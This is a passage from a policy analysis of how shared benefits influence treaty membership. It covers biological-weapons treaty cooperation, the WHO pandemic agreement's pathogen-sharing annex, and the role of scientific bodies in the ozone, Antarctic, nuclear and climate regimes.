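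Supplier states reply that the same treaties oblige them to be careful. The biological treaty forbids members from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, and the chemical treaty has a similar ban. The OPCW calls the task of promoting peaceful trade while upholding the ban "a very delicate balancing-act". Britain and the United States also argue that they provide a great deal of help and do not block legitimate transfers, according to Shearer and colleagues.

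Both supporters and opponents of export controls have reasonable arguments. In 1992 the Australia Group said it would review its chemical controls with the aim of removing them for members of the chemical treaty in full compliance, yet the controls remained. But the Soviet programme showed that a state could belong to the biological treaty and still violate it, and without inspections exporters have little other evidence of compliance. A promise of free exchange is therefore especially hard to keep in a treaty without verification. Inspections alone may not end the dispute, since members of the chemical treaty still disagree about export controls after almost 30 years of inspections.

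It is also hard to tell which members are keeping the promise, because Article X sets no standard for how much a member must share. In 2011, members of the biological treaty encouraged each other to report on their cooperation every two years. Shearer and colleagues count 39 reports, from only 12 countries, the European Union and one international partnership. The chemical treaty has a larger cooperation programme, but the Non-Aligned Movement complains that considerable sums have moved from that programme to other work since 2018.

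Sharing can create suspicion as well as goodwill. In 2022 Russia alleged that Ukrainian public health laboratories with American support were breaking the ban on biological weapons. Ukraine and the United States rejected the allegation, and several other governments described such partnerships as prime examples of Article X in practice. Donors may hesitate to fund a laboratory if a rival can portray it as a weapons site. Dual-use help also carries real dangers, as seen with nuclear technology.

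### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 members of the biological treaty agreed to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would have introduced declarations and inspections. Pearson points out in *Article X* that the negotiators' mandate also required them to consider specific measures to put Article X into effect.

The Non-Aligned countries wanted a Cooperation Committee to oversee the sharing of science and technology. The proposal met resistance because the committee might have prescribed new measures or judged whether members were sharing enough. China and some other countries also called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between members. Other proposals would have created a body to rule on refused exports, which would have required supplier states to defend national security decisions before an international committee.

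In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. It argued that the inspections would put its biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk without catching cheats, and it feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. The talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), some delegations had wanted to continue and could have done so under a different rule.

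Shearer and colleagues think the dispute over export controls may have slowed progress on other issues. It probably did, but the United States objected mainly to the inspections themselves, so a compromise on exports would not have been enough. The United States also had little to gain from shared technology, because it already led the world in biotechnology and would have been one of the main providers.

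### Trading cooperation for verification

Members did not seriously return to verification until their 2022 review conference, which set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's tasks include verification and a "mechanism" for cooperation and assistance under Article X. Guthrie writes that agreement on some form of cooperation mechanism was key to reaching consensus at the conference. This is better evidence than the membership figures that shared benefits influence states, although the offer of cooperation only helped to secure negotiations.

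The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chair circulated in October 2025, set out how the mechanism would work:

- Any member could propose a project, such as training, better laboratories or disease surveillance.
- A steering group of 20 states would choose among the proposals, and a meeting of all members would approve the choices as a single package.
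- A voluntary fund would pay for the projects. The draft encouraged the poorest countries and small island states to cover 5% of a project's cost, and other recipients 10%.
- The treaty's staff would grow from four to seven, partly to run the new work.

Money has been one of the main disputes. India recalled in August 2026 that the discussion had begun with compulsory contributions and moved to voluntary ones for the sake of consensus, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. The next day the United States objected to letting the fund accept money from outside the treaty's membership. Guthrie would judge the mechanism by whether it attracts new money, and he was struck by how seldom delegates discussed this. If donors merely send existing aid through the new fund, recipients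 will gain little.

Delegates found export controls even harder to agree on. The October draft quoted past conferences in support of both sides. One passage said members should not use the ban on helping others acquire weapons as a reason to restrict peaceful transfers, and another called for effective national export controls. By the end of the August session, delegates had accepted a paragraph on restrictions that recalled earlier understandings, but they still disputed part of it.

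States have linked verification to shared benefits only indirectly, and no government has simply offered to accept inspections in return for laboratories. Iran insists that the BWC working group deal equally with every topic in its mandate, which makes it difficult to settle verification first. Some members also want verification to cover all the treaty's provisions, including Article X, so that a supplier might have to answer for refusing an export. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted, some because they wanted Article X included and others because articles beyond the first two also contain prohibitions.

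In December 2024 Russia blocked a widely supported plan to adopt the cooperation mechanism early, along with one for scientific advice. Guthrie regards Iran's objections as substantive but Russia's as procedural. If he is right, a better offer of technology might satisfy Iran but would do little to change Russia's position.

Delegates had agreed on about half of the text by December 2025, 75% by February 2026 and 93.5% by late August, counting passages they had accepted only informally. All of this agreement is provisional, and any member can still reject the whole text if it dislikes the part on exports, money or verification.

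Even if states agreed to everything in the October draft, it would only create another working group, which would discuss verification for a proposed 20 days a year and report to the review conference due in 2032. The draft would not introduce inspections, so developing countries could receive help years before anyone had to accept an inspector, and suppliers would have no guarantee that inspections would follow.

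A few delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators could work on investigating suspected attacks without also having to agree on cooperation. But they would lose the offer of cooperation that helped restart the talks in 2022.

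The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the treaty still had no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

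## Sharing viruses in exchange for vaccines in pandemic agreements

In the weapons treaties, developing countries ask for technology that richer countries hold, but in pandemic talks they also have something to offer. New diseases often appear first in poorer countries, and nobody can make a well-matched vaccine or test without the virus or its genetic sequence. Under the proposed exchange, which diplomats call pathogen access and benefit sharing, a country with an outbreak supplies samples and sequences and gets vaccines, tests, treatments, money or know-how in return.

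A country can bargain over its viruses because it has a legal right to withhold them. According to BIICL, a London institute of international law, states have sovereign rights over pathogens found on their territory, so outsiders who want access need the country's consent and must agree terms with it. This right comes from biodiversity law, which governments wrote mainly for plants and animals.

### Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu

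Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need new samples every year. A network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has collected them since 1952. Countries sent in viruses, WHO's partner laboratories analysed them, and manufacturers received suitable strains for free.

In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that many scientists feared would start a pandemic. Indonesia recorded 42 human cases in 2007, 37 of them fatal. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, the government reportedly did so because an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified viruses from the network without the consent of the countries that supplied them. The virologist Malik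 Peiris recalls in *One world, one health* that Indonesia could not afford the Australian company's vaccine.

Indonesia withheld its H5N1 samples for most of 2007 and demanded better access to vaccines made from them. Other developing countries supported it. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* calls the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous", since scientists needed the samples to see whether the virus was adapting to people. WHO's members called for new rules in 2007 and adopted them in May 2011 as the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

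Indonesia resumed some virus sharing in September 2007, nearly four years before the framework existed. Vaccines can't explain the change, because at that point Indonesia had only the prospect of negotiations. It may have hoped for better terms, given way to pressure, or wanted WHO's help in analysing its own outbreak. The case is better evidence of an effect in the other direction, because Indonesia got technology holders to discuss benefits they had not offered before by withholding viruses they needed. Peter Horby, an infectious disease researcher interviewed alongside Peiris, thinks the refusal did some good for that reason.

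### Contracts and payments for pandemic flu

The framework applies only to flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. *Navigating the policy landscape* describes the framework's two standard contracts. The first covers transfers between laboratories inside WHO's network, which are not supposed to patent the viruses they receive. The second is between WHO and outsiders such as vaccine makers. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO, reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

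Companies sign agreements before a pandemic so that WHO can get its share of the vaccine as it leaves the factory. Companies that use the network also make a yearly payment to help countries with weak health systems prepare. These payments total $28 million a year, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the framework collected $350 million, supported 86 countries and produced more than 100 contracts of the second type in its first 15 years. Those contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. If the world's factories made 4 billion doses in the first year of a flu pandemic, WHO would have a claim on roughly 440 million.

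The money is modest. Even if all of it had gone to the 86 countries, each would have received about $270,000 a year, roughly a third of what the nuclear agency's technical programme spent per recipient in 2007. The claim on vaccines is probably worth much more. The number of contracts is a poor measure of that claim's value, because universities and research institutes also sign them and promise far less than manufacturers.

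No flu pandemic has yet tested the 11%. The last one, in 2009, came before the framework, and WHO had to rely on donations. It distributed about 78 million doses to 77 countries, which Peiris says was not enough for everybody. A contract with a company also does not bind the company's government. In 2009 Australia had its manufacturer supply Australians before exporting vaccine to the United States, and a government could likewise put its own citizens ahead of WHO. According to *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, WHO has also turned out to be a weaker bargainer than countries expected when they negotiated the framework.

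It is harder to tell whether countries now share more viruses. WHO's four headline totals cover money, contracts, countries and vaccine, but not samples. A count of samples could mislead anyway. Indonesia had 55 human cases of H5N1 in 2006 and 12 in 2011, so it would have sent fewer viruses in 2011 even if it had sent one from every case. A fair test would compare the proportion of cases from which countries shared a virus before the dispute, during it and after 2011.

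Some encouraging evidence comes from five Asia-Pacific countries that received money under the framework and consistently share flu viruses with the network. But all five also became better at monitoring flu, so the money may have made them more able to share without making them more willing, much as foreign expertise helped India to eliminate smallpox. The framework also does not always lead to sharing. The New York Times reported in 2018 that China had withheld samples of H7N9, another dangerous bird flu, from American laboratories for more than a year.

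### Vaccines during COVID-19

In January 2020 a Chinese scientist posted the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus online for anyone to use. The first COVID-19 vaccines went into production 66 days later (Fletcher, 2023). That speed is a strong argument for sharing without conditions.

Developing countries drew a different lesson from how the vaccines were distributed. Rich countries bought most of the early supply. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten in low-income countries had. COVAX, the international programme for distributing vaccines, had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by then but delivered just under half of that. It also fell short because India, whose factories were meant to supply much of its vaccine, stopped exports for several months in 2021 during a severe outbreak at home.

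Countries could even be penalized for sharing. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded within days by banning flights from the region.

This experience explains much of what developing countries now ask for. A government can promise before a pandemic to share vaccines, then break the promise when its own voters are dying. Countries that expect this will put little value on general assurances and will want an enforceable claim to vaccines before they hand over a virus.

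### An agreement that no state can sign yet

WHO's members began negotiating a pandemic treaty after COVID-19, which killed up to 20 million people, according to estimates in allAfrica's *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations* (2026). They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. It needs 60 ratifications to enter into force and so far has none, because governments left the annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing unfinished and decided that no state could sign the agreement until it was complete.

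*Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this uncommon in international law. Governments more often sign a general treaty first and settle the difficult details later. For ozone, they signed a general convention in 1985 and agreed on limits in Montreal in 1987.

The unusual order gives developing countries leverage. Rich countries want the agreement's duties to prevent outbreaks and watch for new diseases, but those duties can't take effect until countries settle the terms of exchange. Developing countries also lose from the delay. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments and reserve another 10% for WHO at cost. Cullinan (2026) reports in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* that none of this can begin without the annex. The European Union's chief negotiator,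 Americo Zampetti, complained in September 2026 that the whole agreement was being "kept hostage by this annex".

The agreement has no members yet, so it can't show whether shared benefits raise membership, but the negotiations do show what governments say they want. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement on Hold* reports that a bloc of about 100 low- and middle-income countries has asked for guaranteed access to medical products in return for quickly sharing information about new pathogens. In Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), one delegate says that unless developed countries accept contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share pathogen materials". The article was published by Third World Network, a group that supports the developing countries' position.

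The bloc's conduct is somewhat better evidence than such statements. It has let the talks continue even though its members would probably again be among the last to get vaccines if a pandemic started now.

### The African and European models

In July 2026 the two sides made detailed proposals. The African Group, which represents the 47 countries of WHO's African region, proposed a "federated" model, and the European Union proposed a "hybrid" one.

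| | African Group | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data | National and regional centres | Existing laboratories and databases, including open ones |
| What a manufacturer must do first | Register, accept a data agreement and sign a contract with WHO | Whatever the supplying country chooses |
| Sharing by other routes | Ruled out | Allowed |

In the federated model described in *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), a user registers once with a central catalogue, which passes each request to the centre that holds the virus or data. That centre may add its own terms. The analysis runs on the centre's computers, and the user receives only the results. A manufacturer must also have signed a contract with WHO that reserves 10% of its products for donation and another 10% for sale at cost.

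The hybrid model gives the supplying country three options for samples, which *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026) compares to traffic lights. On green, a laboratory can have the sample after signing a shipping agreement that carries no duty to share benefits. On orange, it must also commit to signing a benefit contract later. On red, it must sign a benefit contract before it receives the sample. Countries can also share viruses outside the WHO system on any terms they like.

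The two models share several features, despite the dispute over them. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for a German political foundation, notes that both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognised databases and binding contracts. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier that would stay attached to any sequence made from it. Although the identifier would not oblige anyone to pay, it would help show who had used which samples and sequences.

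Critics of the hybrid model object mainly to the green option and to databases that let people download sequences anonymously. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network argues that both break the agreement's rule that access and benefits stand on an equal footing. Legal experts quoted in *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* (Muhoozi, 2026) warn that anonymous access would make it hard to trace users and hold them to their commitments.

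Leaving the choice to each country creates another problem. Suppose three neighbours have the same virus, and two choose red while the third chooses green. A manufacturer will go to the third, and the other two will get nothing. Each country may then choose green to avoid being ignored, even if all three would have preferred red. The African proposal avoids this by allowing only one route, but it would work only if nobody posted the virus's sequence elsewhere.

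The European Union and others worry that the African model would slow research. The African Group replies that a European project for sharing genomic data already runs a similar system across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. But that project mostly deals with human genomes, and negotiating a contract could take far longer than running a query, unless manufacturers sign before an outbreak. Vaccine designers also usually need the full sequence, so a rule that lets only results leave the system would have to make an exception for them.

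### The quarrel over binding contracts

In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts that would tie access to viruses to enforceable benefits from the start. The African Group and the Group for Equity, whose 33 members include Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, led the effort. They want manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology, and license pandemic products to more than one producer.

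The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to requiring everyone to sign full contracts from the earliest stages of research. A university team that may never sell anything would face the same terms as a large drug company. Buder reports that they feared rigid rules would slow development, burden small firms and encourage companies to get their viruses elsewhere. Zampetti calls the developing countries' approach "transactional".

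Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity in September 2026, said it is not unusual to want to know what each side has promised. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, said small countries should not have to rely on improvised deals during a pandemic, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Small countries have good reason to prefer a common contract. Brazil and Namibia both have national laws on access to biological material, but Brazil's large public investment in drug production gives it a stronger position when it negotiates alone, according to *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations*.

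Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 WHO's members gave them until May 2027. The members also moved towards the developing countries' position on one point by telling negotiators to prepare "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which makes it harder to base the system on voluntary promises. Negotiators still disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, with WHO negotiating the rest with each company.

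They also disagree about timing. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not promise medical products until a pandemic begins. Most outbreaks never become pandemics, so under those terms a country could share viruses for decades and receive no vaccines in return.

The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement. According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, and his French counterpart, Anne-Claire Amprou, called the talks remarkably constructive. More rounds will follow in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) records that governments reaffirmed that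 they want the annex ready for May 2027, but they had made a similar commitment for May 2026.

### How much leverage a virus gives

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, shares the developing countries' aim but thinks they are pursuing it the wrong way. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), he argues that withholding samples and data gives little reliable leverage, because companies can get pathogens from other sources. He adds that conditions on access would hinder the scientific collaboration that produces vaccines quickly, and that it may be technically impractical to prove which sequence a company used.

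A company may refuse to sign a benefit contract if it can get the virus's sequence elsewhere for free. Suppose it expects to earn $500 million from a vaccine, and the contract would cost it $100 million. If WHO's system is the only source of the virus, the company signs and keeps $400 million. If a free copy of the sequence will appear elsewhere, and each week of waiting costs the company $20 million in lost sales, it will sign only if it expects to wait more than five weeks.

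During Brazil's 2016 Zika outbreak, the country's law on access to biological material held up the sharing of samples and data. Negotiating with Brazil became redundant once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could collect it themselves, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. More recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks also suggest that researchers can get virus data without negotiating with the affected country. Alexandra Finch, who works on a proposed global public health convention, told an interviewer that scientists had shared sequences from these outbreaks on several platforms, some of which require no registration. She thinks a hybrid model fits this practice best, provided that the duties to share benefits are enforceable.

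Pakistan answered this argument in November 2026 on behalf of WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. It said that having a sequence available somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Its delegate added, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

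The second part of that reply is more persuasive. A sequence reaches a public database only if somebody takes a sample, sequences it and decides to publish the result. A country that expects nothing in return may test less or wait before it reports. No other source can make up for that in the first weeks, when an outbreak is easiest to stop. The European Union seems to share this worry, since it wants to prevent countries from identifying a dangerous pathogen and keeping quiet about it. Developed countries have proposed that a country notify WHO within 24 hours. So a country may have little leverage over a company but considerable leverage over other governments, which want early warning, though using it endangers the country's own people first.

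Negotiating as a group also helps African countries. Their delegations may have only one or two negotiators, while some countries send 20 to 25, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). A common position among 47 countries partly makes up for this and leaves manufacturers with fewer rival suppliers to turn to.

Manufacturers signed the influenza contracts, but they might not sign similar ones for other pathogens. Influenza vaccine makers depend on WHO's network for new strains every year, and this lasting relationship gives WHO more influence than a single outbreak would. Makers of coronavirus and Ebola vaccines don't rely on a yearly supply of strains from WHO.

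Love proposes instead that governments require any company that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it has a contract with WHO on access. Scientists could then share viruses freely, and nobody would have to prove where a sequence came from. This deals with both objections, but it moves the leverage from countries with outbreaks to countries with large markets. If Uganda alone refused to register a vaccine, the company would lose few sales and Ugandans would go without the vaccine, whereas a refusal by the European Union would force the company to sign. The scheme therefore depends on the same rich governments that have been reluctant to accept strict contracts.

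### Withdrawals from WHO

The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. It had been WHO's largest donor, giving about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023. President Trump's order blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, political influence from other members, and American dues far higher than China's. The order also took the United States out of the pandemic talks. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave WHO too.

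WHO gives its members early warnings, flu samples and expert advice, but the United States left anyway. The theory of excludable benefits would predict this, since much of what WHO produces is available to everyone. WHO publishes its recommendations for each year's flu vaccine, and American scientists can still read the open databases. A member that leaves loses its vote and some privileged information but keeps access to most of the knowledge.

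The United States has also sought virus samples directly from African governments, rather than through WHO. In late 2025 it began signing health-aid agreements with them, and its draft terms asked them to share samples of dangerous pathogens. A government that accepts such terms gets money now, while the Pandemic Agreement offers vaccines later if enough states ratify it. These deals could weaken the African Group's position because they create another way to get the same viruses. American absence from the Pandemic Agreement could also weaken the group's position, because a virus that reached the United States would be available there without any duty to share benefits, as Zika was in Puerto Rico. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, however.

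Argentina said it would remain in the Pan American Health Organization, the regional body through which Latin American countries buy vaccines together at lower prices, and so kept a benefit it could have lost. This fits the idea that states hold on to benefits reserved for members, but Argentina's objection was to WHO's conduct during COVID-19, and it may have had no complaint against the regional body.

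Neither country depended on WHO for much material help, so their departures are weak evidence on whether benefits keep poorer members in. The withdrawal of the Soviet Union and its allies in 1949 and 1950 is more relevant, because several of them complained that they had received too little in medical equipment and supplies for the dues they paid. Disappointment over benefits may have contributed to their leaving. But the Cold War was at its height, the allies followed Moscow out within months, and they came back only after Stalin's death.

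## Scientists, joint research bodies and developing countries

In the pandemic talks, governments treat knowledge of a virus as something to trade. Research can also affect a treaty without any trade, by changing how much harm governments expect from a danger. Most models of treaty membership omit this effect because in them each state already knows how much the danger will harm it.

### How experts can change what a state wants

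The best-known theory of this process comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. His *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) describes an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim.

Such a network gains influence when governments don't understand a technical problem and ask experts for advice. The experts' account of causes and effects shapes what a government comes to see as its own interest. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, which makes their influence last. If experts in several countries belong to the same network, their governments may reach similar positions without being paid to. Haas accepts that the balance of power between states limits the experts' influence.

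States can read published findings without joining an agreement, but a finding can still make a state more willing to join by showing that the danger is worse, or the remedy cheaper, than its government had thought.

Evidence that the danger is greater does not remove the incentive to free ride, though. In the ten-state game from the section on models, acting costs a state 3.5 and is worth 1 to each state, and the stable agreement has four members. If scientists show that each action is worth 2 to each state, two members are enough to make acting worthwhile, so the stable agreement shrinks to two. Every state acts on its own only if the value rises above 3.5, and then no treaty is needed.

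### Scientists in the ozone talks

Haas applied the theory to ozone in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), using more than 35 interviews. He concluded that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected both the timing and the strictness of the limits. Their influence on the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, mattered most because those two then changed the situation that other governments and companies faced.

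Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Haas's list of members of the epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer includes the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, who proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. If the negotiator counts as a member, the community was bound to influence the American position.

The scientists were also far from certain. Grundmann points out in *The role of expertise in governance processes* that no model had predicted the ozone hole, the severe loss over Antarctica that British researchers reported in 1985, and that scientists took more than two years to explain it. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers were still working out the cause. Grundmann gives much of the credit to scientists, above all Rowland, who campaigned in public and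 had earned enough credibility for people to listen when the hole appeared. *More Problems with the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, a post from the Washington think tank AEI, also rejects the familiar story that scientific consensus led to political action.

The ozone hole gave governments a visible warning while they still had time to act, and perhaps few other catastrophic risks will. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people involved in governing AI and biotechnology. Several thought that better rules would come only after a disaster.

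A more basic objection is that governments listen to scientists when the advice suits them. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, predict a state's position from just two things, how much the damage would hurt it and how much it would cost to prevent:

| | Low cost of prevention | High cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Badly affected | Pusher | Intermediate |
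| Little affected | Bystander | Dragger |

This helps explain why governments with access to the same studies disagreed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pressed for cuts in CFCs, while Britain and France resisted. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans, so it had less to give up. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) adds that companies had unusual influence because the solution depended on technology they controlled.

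But governments rely on experts to work out what their interests are. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did so, and it could not have made that estimate without atmospheric scientists. Science and self-interest both favored cuts in the American case, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

China did not join the agreement until members offered to pay, although its own scientists had pressed the government to act. Their advice may have made China receptive to the offer, but it was not enough on its own.

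### Research as the price of a vote in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty is the clearest case of states accepting joint limits after doing science together. During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, twelve countries ran research programmes in Antarctica on the understanding that the work would not affect any territorial claims. Seven of them had claims, and those of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. According to BELSPO, Belgium's science policy office, the twelve wanted the cooperation to continue. They signed the treaty in December 1959.

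*The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) freezes the dispute over territory. Members keep their existing claims but may not enlarge them or make new ones, and nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty lasts can strengthen its case. The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Voting members may inspect any station at any time.

Any member of the United Nations may join the Antarctic Treaty, but a newcomer can vote only while it carries out "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica. It doesn't always need its own base. The Netherlands qualified by working with other countries' programmes, according to The Antarctic Sun, a news site of the US Antarctic programme.

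Members must make their scientific results freely available, so access to those results can't be what attracts newcomers. Newcomers must do research to earn a vote, which existing members can withhold.

The treaty took effect in 1961 with 13 members, the original twelve and Poland. The Netherlands Treaty Database's *The Antartic Treaty* lists three more accessions in the rest of the 1960s, four in the 1970s (five counting East Germany, which no longer exists) and 18 in the 1980s, including China and India in 1983. The treaty now has 58 members, 29 of which can vote. Of the 17 voting members that joined after the original twelve, 14 had gained the vote by 1990.

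Interest in science alone is unlikely to explain the surge in the 1980s. From 1982 to 1988 the voting members were negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica, and a vote gave a country a say in who might profit. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining instead, and fewer countries joined in the following decade.

Most countries have never joined the Antarctic Treaty. They can read the research and benefit from the peace without paying for an expedition, and their absence does little harm because few of them could threaten Antarctica. According to the Antarctican Society's *Characteristics of the Antarctic Treaty Nations*, the 54 members in 2021 had 63% of the world's population and 80% of its economic output.

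It is less clear whether joint science caused the limits. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, as part of the same research year, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads. Cooperation on the upper atmosphere did not lead the superpowers to limit their missiles. Antarctica had little military value, and the freeze gave both superpowers access to the whole continent. Scientists had shown that the arrangement could work, but governments accepted it where they had to give up little.

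Decades of shared research have not made it easy for states to agree on new limits in Antarctica either. In October 2026, the commission that manages Antarctic marine life failed for the tenth year running to create a new protected area (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). The dispute over krill fishing also continued (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). A 2005 annex on who pays for environmental accidents is still not in force. When Japan decided to accept it in November 2026, eight other states, including the United States and China, had not yet done so (日本時事新聞, 2026, *南極の事故費用、活動の主宰者に負担義務*).

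Research no longer guarantees a newcomer a vote under the Antarctic Treaty. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, explains that an applicant must also accept the treaty's environmental protocol and win the consent of every voting member. In May 2026 Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all failed to win that consent. Russia questioned whether Canada did enough research, since Canada has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure. Other members doubted Belarus's research, but Belarus also supports Russia's war on Ukraine, a voting member.

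Canada has belonged to the treaty since 1988 without a vote, and no member has ever withdrawn. But the deadlock makes the reward less reliable for states considering whether to pay for an Antarctic programme.

### When research answers a state's objection

Joint scientific work contributed more directly to the ratification of a nuclear treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. The United States did not ratify it at first, largely because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site. The two governments then agreed on stricter monitoring, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

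Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. Relations between the two countries were already improving, so it was not the only cause. But the research addressed the specific doubt that was holding up ratification, which Antarctic biology or a general exchange of scientists could not have done.

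Bucknall and colleagues also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, without asking for a treaty in return. A threat to withhold the designs would have been weak, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Threatening to withhold vaccines from a neighbouring country has a similar weakness.

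### CERN and ITER

Some research bodies attract members without asking them to reduce any danger. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 European member states and had 25 after Slovenia joined in June 2025. Its results are public, but members get a say in its plans, jobs for their scientists and contracts for their companies.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They signed its founding agreement in November 2006. Each member supplies parts, and all share the resulting know-how. Bucknall and colleagues describe ITER as a way for rivals to split costs that none wants to bear alone. The project is nine years behind schedule.

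Members of ITER and CERN must keep the shared work peaceful, but they don't have to give up their own weapons. India joined ITER, Israel is a full member of CERN, and India and Pakistan are associate members there, although none of the three belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their membership shows that advanced research can attract states that refuse arms limits, but not whether those states would have accepted such limits in order to join, because neither body required it.

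CERN's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is evidence of how readily research partners exclude a state. CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. It let its cooperation agreement with Belarus lapse in June 2024 and its agreement with Russia lapse that November, but kept working with an international institute based in Russia. Russia did not change its policy towards Ukraine, and CERN is unlikely to have expected it to.

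ITER kept Russia as a member partly because Russian factories were making parts of the reactor, including a large magnet that reached the site in 2023, and the other members would have had to replace those parts. Partners in the simulated Kyoto offer also had the most to lose from excluding a state whose research they needed. Britain, which had taken part in ITER through the European Union, decided in September 2023 not to rejoin and to spend the money on fusion research at home. A state with a good alternative may therefore stay out even when the benefit is reserved for members.

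### Developing countries on expert panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, assesses published research for governments. Scientists from rich countries dominated its early work. In 1990 many developing countries wanted the UN General Assembly to run the negotiations for a climate treaty, partly because they had little influence in the panel.

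The panel has since become much more balanced. By its own count, developing countries and former communist states supplied 37% of the authors and editors for its fifth report, 44% for its sixth and 51% of those selected in 2025 for its seventh. At least one of the two chairs of each working group comes from a developing country, and a trust fund pays for authors from poorer countries to attend meetings. The ozone treaty's technology panel also aims to draw about half its experts from developing countries.

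Having scientists as authors does not give developing countries equal influence, because the panel assesses existing research and rich countries produce most of it. Government delegates also approve the summaries line by line, which gives them some control over how the findings appear. In 2007 the United States and China got warnings in one summary toned down.

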